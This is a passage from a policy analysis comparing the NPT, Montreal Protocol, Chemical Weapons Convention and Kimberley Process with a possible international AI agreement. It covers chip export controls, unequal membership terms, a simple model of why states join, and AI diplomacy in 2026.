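In September 2008 the same group, then 45 governments, exempted India from the condition it had adopted in 1992. The United States had pressed for the change after making a civil nuclear deal with India. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and put the civilian ones under inspection. It also continued its voluntary halt to testing and promised to follow the group's export rules. Under its plan, 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building would come under inspection.

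Supporters could say that the exemption rewarded conduct. India had not broken the treaty, since it had never signed it, and it had a good record of not passing on weapons technology. But the group exempted only India and published no criteria that other countries could meet. Pakistan asked for the same terms and did not get them. It might have failed even under fair criteria, because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China, a member of the group, then agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an older contract covered them.

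Members of the NPT had reason to feel cheated. Brazil and South Africa had given up nuclear programmes and opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, but India could now buy the same fuel and keep its weapons. India applied to join the suppliers' group in 2016, and China has objected that candidates should first join the NPT. India could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it would have to dismantle its arsenal, as South Africa had done before it joined in 1991.

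### Montreal's trade ban and its way out

The ozone treaty restricts non-members much more openly. Under the current text, given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The chemicals included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol cans and to clean electronic parts. Members also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as car air conditioners, and stop importing those from non-members. They had to consider a ban on products made with the chemicals, even if none remained in the finished goods.

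Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol requires members to discourage exporting technology for producing ozone-depleting chemicals to non-members, but it exempts equipment that recycles or destroys the chemicals or helps to develop substitutes. An AI agreement could similarly deny non-members large clusters of chips while giving them evaluation tools and security software, since non-members' safety protects members too.

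The other is paragraph 8, which allows trade with a non-member if a meeting of the parties finds that the non-member fully complies with the treaty's controls and has submitted data to show it. The members used it straight away. Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia from 1 January 1993 until its membership took effect. Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17C* set up a procedure for other non-members. Those that notified the secretariat of their compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993 received a provisional exemption from the export ban. A committee could comment on the data before the next annual meeting made the final decision.

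A state can also be an outsider for one chemical and a member for the rest, because each amendment that adds chemicals needs its own ratification. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* therefore lists established members such as Belgium, Poland and Kenya, which had been slow to ratify an amendment and needed the exemption until they did.

Under paragraph 8, Colombia could see the standard, supply its figures and get an answer from a meeting of many governments. Malaysia, one of the five countries in the American chip rule of November 2026, has no published standard to meet, and the United States alone decides. But the Montreal exemption worked partly because the evidence was simple. Officials can count the tonnes of a chemical that a country makes, imports and exports, while there is no equally simple measure of whether a data centre is safe.

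### Why states joined the ozone treaty

The best early evidence comes from the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), and its main example is South Korea. Korean factories made 36% of the controlled chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have made all of them. Early estimates of the cost of switching were much higher than the aid Korea could expect. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the manufacturers used CFCs. The treaty threatened their access to American and European markets, and Korea joined in 1992.

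The members never imposed the threatened ban on Korea's electronics. They dropped the idea after an expert panel reported in 1993 that inspectors often could not tell whether a manufacturer had used CFCs to clean a circuit board. A credible threat was enough without a ban, at least for a state with a lot of exports to lose.

Financial help persuaded India and China to join the Montreal Protocol. Both had made clear that they would join only if the help was adequate, and few developing countries other than Mexico had joined before members agreed in London in 1990 to create a fund. The fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus another $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals also had an extra ten years to comply. The drawback of these concessions was that consumption of CFCs and related chemicals rose by 95% in China between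 1986 and 1994, while it fell by 88% in the European Union.

The OECD study concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the fund. In its account, the fund first brought in the two largest developing countries, and each new member then shrank the market left for outsiders, which made staying out more expensive.

Later evidence also points to trade. In *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) found that countries in regional trade agreements ratified amendments to the protocol faster, and that the link was stronger where the trade agreement had a clause on ozone. Ratifying an amendment is a different decision from joining the treaty, though, and governments that sign many trade deals may be readier to sign other agreements.

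The protocol's latest amendment is a useful check on the trade explanation. Members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but are strong greenhouse gases. According to the United Nations (2017), the amendment's trade restrictions on outsiders take effect only on 1 January 2033. Yet allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified it by November 2026. Some may have ratified because of the coming restrictions, but these have not yet blocked any sales. Aid is probably a larger part of the explanation, since the fund had by then approved plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million, according to Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

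The trade clause gets states to join but does little to make them comply afterwards. In 1997 members rejected a proposal to ban trade with any member that failed to set up a licensing system. Lundberg and colleagues cite evidence that China later increased its production of one CFC in breach of its commitments. An AI agreement would need a separate penalty for members that break its rules.

### Chemical weapons and the Australia Group

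The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no group of members special privileges. The United States and Russia had to declare and destroy their stockpiles under the same rules as other members, and the United States destroyed its last declared weapons in 2023. All members accept inspections, including of ordinary chemical plants.

The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Its treatment of outsiders follows the schedules:

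- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. Members have never been allowed to transfer them to non-members.
- Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which makes both ink and mustard gas. Members could sell these chemicals to outsiders for the first three years, with a certificate of how the buyer would use them, and had to stop in April 2000.
- Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use in huge quantities to make plastics. Members can still sell these to outsiders that provide a certificate. The convention told members to consider stricter measures after five years, and they did not ban the trade.

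The Chemical Weapons Convention has no counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's paragraph 8, so a non-member cannot buy thiodiglycol from members even if it has no chemical weapons. The ban's three-year delay gave states time to join before they lost supplies, and the prospect of the ban also gave exporters a reason to support joining. When the US Senate debated the treaty in 1997, the American chemical industry lobbied for it, warning that it would lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

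Members of the convention disagree about the export controls that some of them keep against others. In the early 1980s Iraq bought the ingredients for poison gas from Western companies and used the gas against Iran. In 1985 Australia brought together exporting governments to agree on common lists of chemicals and equipment that would need a licence. This Australia Group still meets and has 43 participants, including the European Union. Its lists include chemicals outside the convention's schedules, and equipment such as corrosion-resistant valves and reactor vessels.

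Iran, Cuba and Pakistan, and for many years India and China, argued that the Australia Group's export controls on members of the Chemical Weapons Convention break the convention's bargain. Under Article XI, members may not keep restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations and that impede trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. In the critics' view, a state that has given up its weapons and opened its factories to inspectors has already shown that it will not use imported chemicals for weapons. They could also cite a statement that Australia's ambassador made on the group's behalf in August 1992, as the negotiations were ending. It promised that participants would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for members in full compliance, but the controls stayed in place.

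The group's defenders reply that Article I of the convention forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons "in any way", and that a government cannot keep that promise without checking its exports. They add that a licence requirement is not a ban and that officials refuse few applications. Their best evidence is Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared its stockpile. International inspectors later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017, so an exporter that had treated membership as proof of good conduct would have been wrong.

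Much of the disagreement is about how well inspections work. Extra controls against fellow members are insulting and pointless if inspections reliably catch cheating, but otherwise suppliers will want to decide for themselves what to export, whatever the treaty says. AI evaluation is still immature, so chip exporters would almost certainly keep some controls against fellow members at first. The Australia Group made the mistake of promising to end its controls without saying under what conditions or who would decide.

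India later changed its export lists to match those of the Australia Group, which it had criticised, and became the group's 43rd participant in January 2018. It had evidently objected partly to being left out.

### Diamonds and the waiver

The Kimberley Process covers only rough diamonds. Each parcel that crosses a border must travel in a sealed container with a government certificate that its contents are free of conflict diamonds, meaning stones that rebel movements sell to fund wars against governments. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with each other. Participation is open to any government willing and able to run the controls, so membership depends partly on a government's conduct.

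Participants can also expel or suspend a member. In 2004 they expelled the Republic of Congo after reviewers found that it was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. It returned in 2007 after reforming its controls. Participants suspended the Central African Republic in 2013 after rebels seized power. Members want to avoid these penalties because they would lose access to a market. Expulsion from the NPT would make no sense, since it would free a state from its promise not to build nuclear weapons.

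The Kimberley Process bars its participants from trading rough diamonds with outsiders. This discriminates between countries on its face, so eleven WTO members, including the United States, Japan and Sierra Leone, asked for a waiver. The WTO granted it in May 2003, with effect from the start of that year, and has renewed it since. The waiver lifts the GATT's most-favored-nation duty and its ban on export and import restrictions for this trade. The members were careful not to concede that the scheme would otherwise be unlawful, and gave legal certainty as their reason. The European Union had doubted that a waiver was necessary. The ozone treaty's trade ban has never had one, and no state has brought a WTO complaint against it. A waiver is therefore an easy way to reduce legal risk when few governments oppose the scheme, but the diamond waiver does not show how easily members would grant one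 for AI chips.

There is less research on why states joined the Kimberley Process than on why they joined the Montreal Protocol. The most likely reason they joined is that a few trading centres, such as Antwerp, Dubai and Mumbai, handle most rough diamonds, so a producer outside the scheme would have had almost no legal buyers. It could still have sold diamonds illegally. During the UN embargo on Ivorian diamonds, UN experts reported that smugglers were taking them out through neighbouring countries, where they could enter the legal trade.

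The Kimberley Process's narrow definition of conflict diamonds caused a split similar to the one over the Australia Group. Soldiers killed many miners when Zimbabwe's government took over the Marange diamond fields in 2008, but the stones did not count as conflict diamonds because the government was selling them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, participants could not agree to act against Russian diamonds, because decisions need consensus and Russia is a participant. The G7 governments therefore banned them separately, starting in 2024.

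### Why almost every state joined the unequal treaty

The three true treaties have nearly the same membership, although their terms differ greatly. The early figures in the table show how quickly states joined.

| Agreement | In force | Earlier membership | Recent membership | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1970 | About 130 in 1985 | 191 in January 2021 | India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
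| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 163 in 1997 | 198 in October 2026 | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 87 at the start, 188 in 2009 | 193 in 2025 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan |
| Kimberley Process | 2003 | 54 participants, covering 81 countries, in 2013 | About 60 participants, covering more than 80 countries, in 2024 | Mostly states with little trade in rough diamonds |

The 2021 NPT figure comes from the No More Hiroshima & Nagasaki Museum's *Preventing Proliferation* and includes North Korea, whose withdrawal other members have never formally settled. The Montreal Protocol became the first environmental agreement to include every state when East Timor joined, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009).

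The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states into five that may have nuclear weapons and a large majority that may not, yet almost every state has joined it. Inequality alone does not stop states from joining a treaty, which weakens the argument that an unequal AI agreement would fail to attract members.

The chemical convention, which has equal terms, gained members faster than the NPT. It had 188 after twelve years, while the NPT had about 130 after fifteen. But there were fewer states in 1985, and the Cold War kept some of them out of any treaty that Washington and Moscow had drafted together. Even China and France, which the NPT favoured, did not join it until 1992. The gap in speed is therefore weak evidence that the NPT's unequal terms deterred states.

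Security is probably the main reason so many states accepted the NPT's terms. A state that gives up the bomb wants its neighbours to give it up too, and the treaty provides for inspections of them. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, started inspecting each other in 1991 and joined the NPT in 1995 and 1998. Allies of the United States already had its nuclear protection. Well over a hundred other states gave up almost nothing by promising not to build a bomb, because they had no prospect of building one.

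Pressure explains why some reluctant states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea ratified it in 1975, while the United States and Canada were holding up finance for its reactors. Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet warheads, joined in 1994 in exchange for assurances about its borders, which Russia broke twenty years later. Access to peaceful nuclear technology mattered to states that wanted reactors, though outsiders such as India could buy some too.

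The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but the four states that never joined have about a fifth of the world's population, and three of them have nuclear weapons. Those three and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states besides the original five. An AI treaty with 191 members would fail if the countries where companies train frontier models stayed out.

Members that feel unfairly treated have also made the NPT harder to strengthen. In the 1990s the IAEA asked states to accept an additional protocol allowing wider inspections, after finding that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme while a member in good standing. Most agreed. Brazil refused, and its 2008 defence strategy tied any new restrictions to progress on disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states. Egypt refuses while Israel stays outside the NPT, and has stayed out of the chemical weapons convention for the same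 reason. More than 70 states, none of them nuclear-armed, have joined a separate 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright.

The NPT's review conferences, held every five years, show strain among its members but are poor evidence of the cause. The May 2026 conference ended without agreement, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each failure to a single regional issue, most recently Iran. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, sees continuing splits over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain. Both can be right, since a regional dispute can block agreement among members who are also divided over the bargain itself. Only North Korea has used the right to withdraw on three months' notice.

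### Where the comparisons with AI break

Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) finds the three tiers of the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule structurally similar to the NPT's two classes. One large difference is that governments negotiated the NPT and chose whether to join, while the United States assigned the tiers by itself. The post also objects that countries in the middle tier had no international forum in which to contest their place. But they could have gone to the WTO, as China did over the earlier controls, though they would have had trouble enforcing a ruling.

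The NPT also required most states to forgo something they neither had nor needed. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and a country can do without them. Hospitals, banks, weather services and phone companies in every country use AI chips or rent them, so a state shut out of the chip trade would face losses every year. A cut-off would therefore do more harm than anything in the NPT, and states would give up much more by promising to accept one.

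CFCs resemble chips more closely in this respect. In 1987 American goods and services that involved them were worth $28 billion a year, and an emission did the same damage wherever it happened. But industries that lost access to CFCs invented substitutes that did less harm to the ozone layer. Dugoua (2021) describes how quickly technology changed after the ozone treaty, with production and consumption of CFCs falling by more than 80% within a decade. A country that loses access to Nvidia's chips will also try to develop a substitute, but its own chips can train the same dangerous models, out of sight of an AI treaty's inspectors. Denying chips to countries outside the treaty could therefore work against its goal.

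The ozone treaty's ban on products made with CFCs went unused because customs officers could not identify those products by looking at them. Members of an AI treaty could threaten to refuse goods that a foreign company had designed with an unapproved model, but this would fail for the same reason, since a customs officer looking at a car part could not tell whether such a model had been used to design it.

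Phosgene is the chemical most like AI chips, because buyers can misuse both and industry cannot do without either. For these reasons, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention asked non-members for certificates instead of banning phosgene sales to them. Certificates are easier to write for a chemical because a factory uses it up, and an inspector can compare the amount that came in with the plastic that went out. But a data centre can run a hospital's software in the morning and train a weapons model in the afternoon on the same machines.

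The supply of advanced chips is also far more concentrated, since TSMC makes most of them and a few American companies design them. The ozone treaty's members had to offer India and China money because both could have made their own CFCs, as Korea had begun to. No outsider can quickly make chips as good as TSMC's, so a handful of governments could cut off everyone else without first building a wide membership or paying for it. An AI agreement would therefore have a stronger threat than any of the four earlier treaties had, and its founders would have less reason to bargain with the states they want to bring in.

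Model weights are harder still, because none of the four agreements deals with something that a thief can copy. The IAEA measures nuclear material in kilograms and treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so if that much leaves a store, the inventory shows a loss. A Kimberley certificate travels with a particular parcel of diamonds. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no inventory shows a loss. Once a state outside the agreement has the weights, a ban on selling it the model achieves nothing, and members can only limit its access to the chips needed to run the model.

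## What unequal rules do to other states' willingness to join

A handful of governments could cut non-members off from advanced chips, so the founders of an AI agreement can make a strong threat. A government deciding whether to sign will weigh that threat against several other factors, and unequal terms affect most of them.

### A model of the choice

A state gains by joining if

access + safety > cost of compliance + loss of independence + value of staying out

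A state deciding whether to join weighs the benefits of membership against its costs and what the state could get by staying out. The benefits are the chips and models it would have as a member, plus any safety gains that outsiders don't get, such as early warning of incidents. The costs are spending on inspectors, security and paperwork, and a loss of independence, which depends on how much the government minds letting others decide for it. Staying out is worth everything the state can still get as an outsider, including chips it buys on ordinary commercial terms.

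This example uses an invented middle power that has large data centres but no advanced chip factory. The founders could offer it a fixed lower status, with a permanent cap on chips and no vote on the rules. They could instead offer it equal status, with full access, once inspectors confirm that it meets the founders' own standard. Or they could make no offer. The figures below are also invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

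| | Fixed lower status | Equal status on proof of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 6 | 10 |
| Safety | 3 | 4 |
| Cost of compliance | −2 | −4 |
| Loss of independence | −4 | −2 |
| Worth of the offer | 3 | 8 |

Compliance costs more under the equal offer because proof is expensive. Independence costs less because the founders accept the same inspections.

Suppose staying out is worth 4 to the state, with 3 from the chips and models it buys from the founders and 1 from everything else. The fixed lower status is worth 3, so the state refuses it and gets 4, the same as with no offer. Equal status is worth 8, so it joins.

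A rival supplier changes what a state gains or loses by joining. Suppose another country offers chips or open models worth 3 a year, with no conditions. The founders can also stop selling to outsiders, which removes the 3 that comes from the founders. The table shows the result in each situation.

| Situation | Value of staying out | Gain from fixed lower status | Gain from equal status |
|---|---|---|---|
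| Founders sell to outsiders, no rival | 4 | −1 | +4 |
| Founders sell to outsiders, rival supplier | 7 | −4 | +1 |
| Founders cut outsiders off, no rival | 1 | +2 | +7 |
| Founders cut outsiders off, rival supplier | 4 | −1 | +4 |

The case for unequal terms is in the third row. If the founders control the whole supply and are willing to withhold it, the state accepts second-class membership because staying out is worse. The founders then get its signature without admitting it to the top group, where it might cheat. Once a rival supplier appears, the founders can take away only the part of the outside value that they supply themselves.

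The result depends on the numbers. If the government put its loss of independence under the fixed offer at 2 instead of 4, the offer would be worth 5 and the government would join in the first row. Many states that signed the unequal nuclear treaty were probably in this position, since they had never wanted a bomb. If the burden of proving good conduct were 9 instead of 4, because the state had to build an evaluation institute from nothing, equal status would be worth only 3 and the government would refuse that too.

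### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus analyzed a fuller version of this problem for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each country pays for its own emissions cuts, but the benefits spread across the world, so each does best by free-riding, which means letting the others cut while it does not.

Nordhaus modeled the world as 15 regions, each of which could join a club or stay out. Members had to put at least an agreed price on carbon dioxide emissions, and they charged a uniform tariff on everything they imported from nonmembers. He ran the model with four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and with tariffs from zero to 10%. In each case he looked for a stable coalition, one whose membership no region or group of regions would gain by changing.

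Without a tariff, the only stable outcome had minimal emissions cuts. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all regions. Higher carbon prices needed higher tariffs, and at $100 a ton even a 10 per cent tariff did not get every region to join.

States can also free-ride on rules against AI accidents. If the main developers test their models properly, people in non-member states are safer too, so safety alone gives those states little reason to join and pay for inspectors. A penalty on outsiders can give them a reason. Penalties probably have the same limit here, since a threat large enough to get states to accept modest obligations may be too small to get them to accept strict ones.

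But Nordhaus's club was open to every region on the same terms. Any region that charged the agreed carbon price escaped the tariff, so the penalties depended on a region's conduct. The study supports penalizing outsiders while giving all members equal status. It has no bearing on a permanent lower class of member, which he did not model.

Three of Nordhaus's assumptions also fit chips poorly. His club members gain by keeping their tariff, because it brings in revenue and can turn prices in their favour. A country that refuses to sell chips loses the sales, so each member would be tempted to let its own companies sell while the others held back. He assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but China can ration rare earths. He also assumed that outsiders had no rival club to join.

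### How strong the rival suppliers are

Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, finds that countries in the Global South are gaining choices as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. These countries still have much more choice in models than in chips.

In 2025, a country that lost access to Nvidia's chips could not simply have switched to Huawei's. In May, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could breach US rules. Six days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend-based servers by 2026, but her office withdrew the remarks almost at once. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. Huawei has had time to expand since then.

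Unlike chips, open models have no production limit, and nobody can withdraw one after its release. Each good open model therefore weakens a threat to cut a state off from closed models, while a threat to cut it off from chips keeps most of its force.

### Objections to the 2025 tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule has so far come closest to offering other states a fixed lower status. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025. The same day, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič issued a statement of concern about its limits on selected EU countries, calling the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Poland and Switzerland, both in the rule's middle tier, also objected.

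The Europeans objected on practical grounds as well as over status. Goods move freely inside the EU's single market, so a cap on Poland and none on Germany would have required policing the border between them. A company with data centres in both countries would have faced different limits in each.

The EU criticized the rule but did not retaliate in the months before the Trump administration dropped it. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and would work towards security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States promised to try to ease exports once those requirements were in place.

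So European governments that had protested against tiers were willing, seven months later, to discuss conditions they could meet through their own conduct. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the chip passage was part of a wider trade deal that the EU accepted under threat of higher tariffs, and the passage recorded intentions without creating a binding duty.

A case in the United Arab Emirates is better evidence that pressure can work when a company can respond to it. American officials had worried about the Chinese ties of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The pressure was entirely one-sided, but G42 could improve its standing by changing its suppliers. However, Washington negotiated the terms case by case, so G42 could not read them in advance, and other companies in the Gulf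 had no assurance of the same bargain.

### Five governments in November 2026

The licence requirement BIS announced on 16 November named Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. None of the four Southeast Asian governments responded by threatening to withdraw cooperation.

Singapore defended its reputation. Its ministries also said they were exploring ways to facilitate "trusted access" for local businesses, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). In effect, they were asking for a way for Singaporean companies to qualify. Singapore had already acted against diversion in February 2025, when its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia.

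Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the government was "prepared" for the rule. According to Ang's account of the interview, she said that Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China, and that officials would examine companies, especially data centres, more closely. The value of this promise depends on what Thai officials do next.

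Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effect on investment. Earlier in 2026, before the announcement, Indonesian officials had raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested. According to Ang, they found unused server racks with the graphics processors missing, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

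Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November, three days before the announcement, that it was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country and, if so, whether they had left lawfully. This added to Malaysia's permits and its October seizure. Later that month, it advised its data centres not to serve Megaspeed.

Brazil has contested American trade measures more formally, though the WTO panel it requested that month concerns tariffs. It has also been spending on its own AI capacity under a 2024 national plan worth about 23 billion reais over five years.

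Defenders of unequal rules can find considerable support in this record. Malaysia kept cooperating even after the licence rule covered its own importers. None of these governments needed a treaty or equal status to act. States that need American chips will evidently accept a lot of unequal treatment to keep access to them.

Most of these actions came before the November rule, though, and they responded to requests about specific shipments. They are evidence that such requests work, at least when the one asking controls the supply, but they provide little evidence on whether a blanket licence requirement adds anything. A fall in Malaysian and Indonesian inspections in 2027 would suggest that the rule removed a reason to inspect, while an increase would strengthen its supporters' case.

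Enforcing chip export controls is a much smaller commitment than joining a safety agreement. A customs service can inspect shipments without the government giving up any say over national policy. Under a treaty, the same government would have to admit foreign inspectors, report accidents and perhaps refuse to license a profitable domestic model. A state that complies with an export rule because it has no choice may well bargain hardest over these obligations, since the agreement is its first chance to give or withhold consent.

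In December 2025, Singapore attended the founding summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply of chips and AI infrastructure. Eleven months later, it was on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion. A government considering a new American-led agreement will value the promised access less if it thinks membership would not protect it from this sort of reclassification.

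### After the June directive

The June 2026 directive, which made access to two Anthropic models depend on citizenship, affected states that had done nothing to provoke it. Canada's government had obtained access to Mythos earlier the same month (Rieger 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Canadian commentators concluded that middle powers needed guaranteed access to foreign frontier models and that relying on American technology was risky. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Toronto AI company Cohere, called the decision a "massive wake-up call". He had a commercial interest in saying so, since Cohere sells models to customers who want an alternative to American suppliers.

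A government that wants guaranteed access is likely to join an international agreement, because only the United States and a few others can give that guarantee. If it decides to build its own models instead, staying out becomes more valuable to it.

Governments committed much of their money for domestic AI before the directive. Canada announced a C$2 billion programme for computing power in 2024, with up to C$240 million going to Cohere, and added about C$925 million for public AI infrastructure in its 2025 budget. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025. India approved its IndiaAI Mission, worth a little over $1.2 billion, in March 2024, and chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model in 2025. These governments could still buy almost any American model at the time, and were mostly concerned with industry, language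 and general dependence on foreign technology.

The directive therefore cannot have caused the turn to domestic AI, though it gave supporters a vivid example and made the programmes harder to cut. It affects access more directly. The European Commission and its cybersecurity agency are drafting their blueprint for structured access to advanced models, and the leaders of 20 countries have asked for trusted evaluation to be available in every region. Both are requests for rules that a well-designed agreement could grant.

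India has hedged against the same dependence. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026 while continuing to fund its own models. It was not among the founders of the AI organisation that China set up in July, according to *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026).

### China's organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that no state had formally announced it would join until 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, Brazil, ten African states and twelve Asian ones.

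Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania joined the earlier signatories on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement domestically (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Its legislature ratified the text on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

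The terms of the World AI Cooperation Organization are light enough that a government can support them all without changing how its companies build or test models. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds joint research and smaller inequalities in access.

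In the model's terms, WAICO requires almost no compliance and little loss of independence, so even a modest gain in access or standing makes joining worthwhile. It is promoted as a source of standing as much as technology. Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Indonesia gave economic development and the UN's development goals as its reasons for joining, according to the state news agency ANTARA.

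Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil signed in July and came under the American licence requirement in November, so the requirement cannot have been their reason for joining. Membership does not explain which countries the requirement covers either, since Vietnam had signed but is not covered, while Singapore and Thailand are covered but were not among the July founders.

WAICO is a weak rival to a serious safety agreement for now. Its members can still join other agreements, and Kazakhstan's president, who praised it in Shanghai, also signed the 20-country appeal for control of frontier models. It would become a stronger rival if China tied chips, computing power or preferential access to its best models to membership, and EconoTimes reports that it will focus on practical partnerships and capacity in the Global South. A safety agreement that gave those 38 states a fixed lower status would give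 them a reason to consider whatever China offered.

### The UN process

The United Nations offers states the most equal terms but the fewest benefits. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. The first session of the dialogue is due in Geneva in July 2026 and the next in New York in 2027.

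The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Although the nationality limit treats people differently by nationality, it favours equality, because without it American and Chinese researchers could fill most of the seats. The panel assesses evidence but makes no rules, and its remit excludes military AI.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump said that the United States also opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

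A UN body can therefore recruit almost every state except the United States, which has the most chips and the strongest models. A group led by Washington can offer access to them, but it has to persuade other governments that the terms will last. AI companies have at least begun to appear at the UN. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on AI risks in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

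### Washington and Beijing since September

China faces the harshest American rules, so its willingness to deal with the United States is the hardest test of the idea that unequal treatment drives states away. Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the new working groups.

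EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US-China dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, but China's public summary listed neither. According to the article, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

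On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, the US and China would share testing methods at a coming dialogue in Shenzhen. By 17 November, they had not announced a separate date for it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and "minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a list of topics to a set of limits. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two countries plan to draw up an action plan for relations in general. Ng's *Trump,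 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

It is therefore unclear whether officials held the November dialogue as a meeting with an agenda. The presidents discussed the subject, but that is different from experts comparing how they test models.

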